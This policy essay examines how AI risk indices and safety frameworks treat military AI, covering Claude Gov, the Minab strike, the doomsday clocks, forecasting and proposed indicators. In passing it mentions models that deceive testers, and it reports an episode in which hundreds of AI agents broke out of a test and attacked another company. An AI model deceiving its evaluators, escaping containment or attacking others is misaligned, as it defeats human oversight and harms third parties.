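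This approach suits state customers badly. The Pentagon is an authorised user and may want the abilities that the safeguards are meant to block. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said that its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. That makes sense for intelligence analysts who have to read about weapons. But if a developer judged the public model safe partly because it refuses dangerous requests, that judgement doesn't automatically hold for a version that refuses fewer of them.

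The developer may also know very little about how the military uses its model. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that such a use wouldn't violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times that many. But the law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or an attack without meaningful human oversight, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A strike that officers approved would probably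 not count, even if an inquiry found that a frontier model had contributed to the mistake.

The companies' tests are still useful to a government that buys their models. A model that can break into computer networks for a criminal can probably do so for an army, and a model that deceives its testers is a bad choice for a military headquarters. But the tests don't measure how well a model ranks targets using old data, or how often officers correct it.

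### The ranking that includes military work

The Future of Life Institute added an indicator called "Military Use of AI" to its index in the summer of 2026. The indicator covers how much a company develops or supplies AI for armed forces, and the policies, transparency and safeguards that govern this work. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence gathered up to June 3.

The indicator is one of nine in the "Current Harms" domain, which is one of six. The experts could weight indicators as they liked. If they had weighted them equally, military work would have made up 1/54 of the overall score, or just under 2%. Falling from an A (4.0 points) to an F (0) on this indicator would then have lowered a company's overall score by about 0.07 points, while Anthropic, in first place, led OpenAI by 0.38.

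The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to Minab, but credited its limits on domestic surveillance. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, a B-. The reviewers made no such comment about Mistral, a French developer, although its chief executive had said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Mistral and xAI both got an F in the domain, but the reviewers' published criticisms of them were about weak results on safety tests and sexual images of children. Readers therefore can't use the grades to compare the companies' military work.

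The evidence behind the indicator is more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute lists each company's military deals with dates and sources, and warns that some claims rest on disputed reporting. The list covers who sells what to whom, but has very little information on how reliably the models work in military use.

### One model, from public release to a classified network

The table uses Google's Gemini as an example of which assessments apply as a model moves into military use. Google updates Gemini often, so the version on a military network may differ from the public one, but the steps are the same. The last row is hypothetical because there is no public evidence that Gemini helps choose targets.

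| Step | What applies | What remains unassessed |
|---|---|---|
| Google tests the model before release | Google DeepMind's safety framework | Use by a state customer |
| Google releases it to the public | The AI Act's model duties in Europe; the two international reports, for AI in general; the Future of Life Institute's grades for Google | How it performs in a military system |
| The Pentagon puts it on GenAI.mil (December 2025) | Pentagon security rules; the index's military indicator | Whether its answers are good enough for the work |
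| The Pentagon agrees to use it on classified networks (reported May 2026) | Pentagon security rules and internal checks; the index records the deal | Anything the Pentagon doesn't publish |
| An officer uses it to rank targets | The laws of war; the military's own targeting procedures | Its error rate, and how often officers catch the errors |

In June 2025 Google's cloud service received Impact Level 6 authorisation, which allows it to handle secret data. Security authorisation is easy to mistake for a safety assessment, but the level reflects how well the service protects information, not whether a model running on it might confuse a school with a barracks.

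The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't fill the gap in the last row, because an officer would still choose the target. If the model contributed to a disaster, the military would probably investigate, but it might not publish its findings.

The UN panel argues that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, environment and users. By that standard, Google's tests of the public model can't replace an assessment of the same model at a military headquarters. The panel is not allowed to do that assessment itself.

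### Reasons for leaving military use out

The main legal reason for leaving military use out is state sovereignty. A government may accept outside rules on its hospitals' software but refuse them for its army. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act's preamble says that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

The need for consensus probably matters more at the UN. The panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran. They serve as individuals, but a chapter on AI targeting in the Iran war would have tested their ability to agree. A few governments have held up a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. Keeping that dispute out of the panel lets it report on children's safety, jobs and cyberattacks.

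Consensus is a less clear explanation for why the report by Bengio and colleagues leaves out military use. They say their advisory panel of government nominees gives only technical feedback, but IISD, a Canadian-based think tank, says in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* that the panel shapes the report's scope. The published list of countries that nominated members includes China and Ukraine but neither the United States nor Russia. If Bengio and colleagues left out armed forces to win over the major military powers, they only partly succeeded.

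Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out military use than it seems. Armies rarely publish error rates, so a military chapter would have little field data to summarise. But Bengio and colleagues cover loss of control while acknowledging that evidence on future risks comes largely from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Similar evidence exists for military AI, including the war games with language models and the experiment on West Point cadets.

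Supporters of the division also argue, correctly, that the expertise lies with weapons lawyers, officers and arms control specialists, but those people mostly meet to negotiate. When delegates in Geneva removed the requirement for human checks on AI-identified targets, they were looking for wording that Russia and the United States would accept, and nobody had to say whether such checks work.

The strongest objection to the exclusions is that they leave out some of the actors who could do the most harm. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, far more than any terrorist group could. It is reasonable to study novices first, because AI may help them more than it helps states that already have experts. But that reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear command or large-scale targeting, where states are the only users that matter.

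The UN panel's limit could still change. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026), and the panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. But the General Assembly would have to lift the restriction, which it adopted with no votes against.

Developers have less reason to wait, because they don't need dozens of governments to agree before they change a safety framework. They could test their models on invented targeting problems, with outdated records and misleading images, and publish the error rates without revealing secrets. The results would give military officers and everyone else some idea of how often to expect a wrong answer, though they wouldn't show how an army uses the model.

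## Do the indices measure the risk?

Each reading of the AI Safety Clock or the Doomsday Clock is a panel's judgement, which nobody can check by repeating a measurement. A reader can't tell from either clock whether military AI has become more dangerous. If a developer published a model's error rate on a set of targeting problems, another laboratory could run the same problems and compare the results.

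### Five tests of a measurement

The table covers the three publications that give readings. The Global Challenges Foundation's chapter gives none, so there is nothing to test.

| Test | AI Safety Clock (IMD) | Doomsday Clock | Global Risks Report survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define its end point? | Loosely, in several wordings | Loosely | Yes, with a size of harm and fixed dates |
| Does it publish weights? | No | No | Needs none, because respondents' answers produce the ranking |
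| Could others reproduce it? | No | No | Partly, by asking a similar group the same questions |
| Has it moved back? | Never, in four moves | 8 times in 27 moves | Ranks rise and fall |
| Has anyone checked it against outcomes? | No published check | No published check | No published check |

The survey does best, but it measures what respondents think, and it has no entry for military AI.

IMD has described midnight in at least three ways. At the launch, it was the point where uncontrolled general AI "could inflict significant harm". In September 2025, it was the moment when such AI could become uncontrollable or badly misaligned with human interests, which is nearly circular because the AI is uncontrolled by definition. In March 2026, it was a tipping point where the AI "could be dangerous for humanity". All three versions depend on the word "could", so midnight is the moment when harm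 becomes possible. Nobody could observe that moment or prove that it hadn't already passed.

IMD also doesn't publish a rule for turning its news feeds and expert opinions into minutes. Its March account included some good news, such as progress in safety research and the enforcement of European AI law, but readers can't tell how much, if at all, this held the clock back. Four moves in 18 months are too few to show that the clock can only go forward.

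The Doomsday Clock has a better record on this point. By 2022, it had moved back eight times and forward 16 times, according to *The Doomsday Clock*, The Walrus's interview with Rachel Bronson, then president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She said arms control agreements and changes in military posture tend to move it back. It has since moved forward three more times, most recently in January 2026, as GDN Online reported.

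Nobody can check IMD's clock against the catastrophe that midnight represents, but IMD has named some earlier signs to watch for. In March it wrote that the clock's next move might depend on whether frontier models began to plan over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test together and attacked another AI company, an episode that NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists among the signs of danger. That looks a lot like coordination, but the clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in September. IMD doesn't update the clock on a fixed schedule, so it may count the attack later. Until it does, readers can't tell whether IMD judged the attack unimportant or hadn't considered it.

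### The value of a minute

The AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in 18 months, or about 0.61 minutes a month. The March reading was 18 minutes to midnight. At the same rate, the clock would reach midnight about 29 months after that reading, in late August 2028.

The date is meaningless because it depends on which curve is chosen. A line through only the latest move, two minutes in six months, reaches midnight in September 2030. It is just as reasonable to assume that the clock loses a constant share of the time remaining, in which case that time halves about every 26 months and the clock never reaches midnight. An analyst can't determine which curve fits best, because a minute on the clock doesn't stand for any quantity, such as a percentage point of probability.

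IMD doesn't encourage such calculations. It compares predicting uncontrolled general AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. But a clock face makes it natural to work out how much time is left, and anyone who writes a headline about the "biggest leap yet" is treating four minutes as twice as much as two.

The Doomsday Clock has the same problem. Its largest move was in 1991, when it went back seven minutes, from 10 minutes to midnight to 17, after the Cold War ended. In January 2026 it moved forward four seconds, less than a hundredth as far. A second more likely represents a much larger change in risk than it used to, because the board has little room left before midnight, than the events of 2025 were trivial by comparison. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a 2016 blog post written when the clock stood at three minutes to midnight, asked whether the board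 would eventually have to count in seconds. The board began doing so in 2020.

At most, both clocks rank years, with a later time meaning a worse situation. Even this ranking is doubtful over long periods, because the Bulletin's list of dangers has grown. The Bulletin considered only nuclear weapons in 1947, formally added climate change in 2007, and has since given more attention to disinformation and new technologies. Saying that its clock is "closer than ever" to midnight therefore compares today's list of dangers with the shorter list used during the Cold War.

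### Drones on a clock about general AI

IMD's clock is about AI that escapes human control, but much of its military evidence is about procurement and guided drones. Networked weapons are relevant because an escaped general AI might take them over and use them to act. This reasoning applies poorly to the tracker in a Ukrainian drone, which operates mostly after the radio link has failed. Ukraine could double its output of such drones without bringing uncontrolled general AI any closer.

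A reader who used the clock to follow military AI would also have missed the most important event of the period. IMD's account of its March 16 reading doesn't mention Maven, the school in Minab or the American campaign against Iran, which had begun on February 28. The war may have come too late for the analysis, or IMD may not have seen a link to uncontrolled AI.

The same account gets the order of events wrong. IMD says that Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands and that "shortly afterwards" Anthropic announced it was replacing its safety policy with a looser Frontier Safety Roadmap. But the new policy came out two days before the refusal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives that day as its release date. Amodei published his refusal on February 26, which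 is consistent with O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*. The roadmap is also a section of the new policy, not a replacement for the policy.

IMD's order of events makes Anthropic appear to refuse the Pentagon and then weaken its own rules. The dates don't support that sequence, though the Pentagon had been pressing the company since the autumn and might have influenced the policy. The mistake probably didn't change the reading, since both events fall within the same six months. But IMD's written account is the only part of its method that outsiders can check, so they couldn't detect errors in the dashboard.

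### Double counting

An index can count one event several times, and the March 2026 account may do so. IMD says it covers October 2025 to March 2026, but it lists President Trump's January 2025 repeal of Joe Biden's AI safety orders. IMD had already given American deregulation as a reason for moving the clock in February 2025. The Pentagon's contracts worth up to $200 million date from mid-2025, before the clock moved in September. In September IMD also wrote that AI agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". Six months later it described the same change as the defining shift of the new period.

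Some of this may be background that added nothing to the reading. Without published weights, readers can't tell.

Double counting across publications is harder to notice. Payne's finding that models crossed the nuclear threshold in 95% of war games appears in IMD's account, in newsletters and in policy briefs. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon counted towards both IMD's clock and the Future of Life Institute's company grades. Someone who sees all of these may think several groups have independently reached the same conclusion.

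In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology shows how much it can matter whether experts' evidence is independent. He imagines two experts whose evidence supports a coming catastrophe to degrees of 4.5% and 6%. The combined support is 7.8% if their evidence is independent, but 5.2%, roughly the average, if they have merely read the same articles.

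The gap widens with more sources. Suppose four publications each give a reader 10% support for some danger, and none contains evidence against it. The combined support is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, if they are independent, but still 10% if all four rely on one study.

### The critics and the Bulletin's reply

The Scientific American post argues that the Doomsday Clock measures how worried its board is. It also objects to combining dangers with very different timescales in one setting, since a nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the clock in 1947, chose the original setting of seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

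A newsletter post from 2026, *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, makes a similar complaint about "elite anxiety" and adds that the clock drifted away from midnight in the 1960s despite several nuclear near-misses. For example, the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved it back to 12 after a treaty restricted nuclear tests. The superpowers may well have been safer in 1963 because the crisis had frightened them, so this record doesn't prove that the clock was wrong. But it does mean that a reading can't show how dangerous a particular month is.

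The newsletter also criticizes the board for counting AI as a threat and mostly ignoring its benefits. This is a fair objection to any index of military AI, which should count software that catches an outdated target record as well as software that uses one. But most of the newsletter's examples, such as electricity grids and drug discovery, have nothing to do with war, so they don't address the board's concern about a leader relying on opaque software in a nuclear crisis.

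The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told Scientific American that the clock's setting is experts' best judgement and doesn't come from an equation. He said he understood why people want to treat it as a metric. He wouldn't describe the procedure in detail. Bronson called the clock a symbol and its setting a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a forecast. Experts can judge that a situation has worsened without putting a number on it, as doctors often do. But if the board is only comparing this year with earlier ones, "safer", "unchanged" and "more dangerous" would be enough, and the 85 seconds add a precision that the board doesn't claim. Press coverage can also give military AI more emphasis than the board does. The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) put the scientists'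 concern about AI in military systems just under its headline, although the board's main statement gave the subject one sentence and one recommendation.

IMD and the Bulletin could make their judgements easier to test, without inventing a formula, by publishing each expert's assessment and reasons. IMD argues that combining experts improves accuracy, especially when each works independently. Publishing the individual assessments would show whether the experts nearly agreed or were split into two camps whose views were averaged.

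### Forecasts

Forecasting panels give probabilities for events with a clear description and a deadline, so organisers can score the answers. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

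No well-known panel seems to publish regular forecasts on military AI. The nearest thing is a survey of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to NDTV, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% without further safeguards. The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so the 10% estimate is a poor guide to the chance of mass death. It also doesn't separate military causes from others.

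*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a good theory from which to derive the chance of human extinction. The argument also applies to nuclear war started by AI, and scoring such forecasts against later events doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of such a war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. A decade without one has a 90% chance if the first is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so it would hardly help anyone choose between them.

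Forecasts about smaller events are easier to score. A panel could estimate whether the Pentagon will publish its Minab inquiry by the end of 2027, or whether a nuclear-armed state will confirm that it uses machine learning to classify missile warnings. Scoring the answers to dozens of such questions would show which forecasters know the subject. Those forecasters would probably make better estimates about a war, but their estimates would still be guesses.

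A panel can only answer the questions it is asked. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes finding more questions by having analysts describe plausible catastrophes, estimate the losses and probability of each, and repeat the process. This suits military AI well, since few people before 2026 would have thought to ask about an unconnected record of a school wall. The resulting probabilities are no more reliable than any others, so the method is better for finding dangers than for ranking them.

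### Incident records

Incident databases collect cases of harm that have already happened, usually from news reports. This grounds them in fact, but deciding which cases to include is hard. One database could reasonably record the Minab strike as an AI incident and another as an intelligence failure.

Counts can also mislead. If journalists uncover 10% of mistaken strikes one year and 30% the next, the count triples even if the number of mistaken strikes stays the same. The total number of strikes matters too. A campaign with 10 mistakes in 1,000 strikes has an error rate of 1%, while one with 20 mistakes in 13,000 strikes has twice as many incidents but an error rate of about 0.15%.

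The Federation of American Scientists recommends incident reporting and better indicators. It also suggests policymakers ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence would arrive in time. For a nuclear false alarm, an incident record alone would come too late. Records of near-misses would be more useful, but armed forces rarely publish them.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

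Lohn's proposal addresses a weakness of single numbers, which mix randomness with ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star on the next roll is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance.

In general, let *C* be the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, *N* the weight of evidence against it and *I* the share that is unknown, so that the three add up to 1. Then:

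**Belief = C**

**Plausibility = 1 − N**

**Probability = C / (C + N)**

| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would put the probability at 25% if asked. A government that heard from the well-informed expert should reduce the danger, while one that heard from the other expert should first find out more.

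The strength of the evidence about military AI varies widely. There is strong evidence that the United States used AI decision support heavily in Iran, but almost nothing is known about whether Chinese early-warning software uses machine learning. The position of a clock's hand can't show that difference. Lohn makes a similar point about the 95% result, noting that experts still don't know how far leaders would defer to AI.

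The method has its own problems, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and report no ignorance. One standard rule for combining their estimates gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, lower than either expert's figure, because it counts each estimate as strong evidence against a catastrophe. Another rule treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Experts also have less practice with these numbers than with probabilities.

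There is hardly any public evidence against frightening claims about a rival's secret programme, so their Plausibility is close to 100%. An official who wanted to skip tests and deploy first could quote that figure without mentioning that their Belief is near zero. Anyone who uses the method for military AI should always publish both numbers together.

### A military indicator with five inputs

A more transparent indicator would start with countable quantities. The five inputs below match the main ways military AI could contribute to a large war.

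| Input | Why it matters | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strikes per 1,000 strikes | Each could hit something the enemy considers vital | Partly, through investigators on the ground |
| Share of AI-recommended targets that reviewers reject | A rate near zero may mean that nobody is really checking | No |
| Autonomous weapons fielded with tests or reviews waived | Shows whether speed is overriding caution | Partly in the United States, hardly elsewhere |
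| False nuclear alerts involving AI, and the time staff took to catch them | Closest to the worst outcome | No |
| Scheduled crisis talks held and urgent calls answered | Shows whether rivals can explain an accident | Mostly |

Because of secrecy, outsiders can't get any data on the rejection rate or the nuclear alerts. Much of the data on waivers is also unavailable, since the Pentagon sends its reports to Congress and other armies seldom publish any. The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because reviewers should seldom reject recommendations from software that is nearly always right. Armies could solve this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

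An index with secret inputs should be reported as a range rather than as a single number that relies on estimates. Suppose an index averages five inputs, each scored from 0 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous). Mistaken strikes score 6, waivers 5 and crisis talks 4, and the other two inputs are secret. The index is 3 if both secret inputs score 0 and 7 if both score 10, so it should be reported as "between 3 and 7". Scoring each secret input as 5 would give an index of 5.0, but two of the five scores behind it would be invented.

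Equal weights are also hard to defend, because failing to catch a false alarm in a nuclear force could do far more harm than failing to answer a phone call. But weighting the inputs by danger would make the total harder for an outsider to estimate. If the nuclear input counted for 40% of the total and the others for 15% each, the range would widen to between 2.25 and 7.75.

Governments choose to keep some of this information secret. In 1980, during a tense period with the Soviet Union, senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on false alerts in the US missile warning system. A government could release similar figures today after a delay, without describing its sensors or software. Even a yearly count of false alerts would narrow the range more than adding many news feeds.
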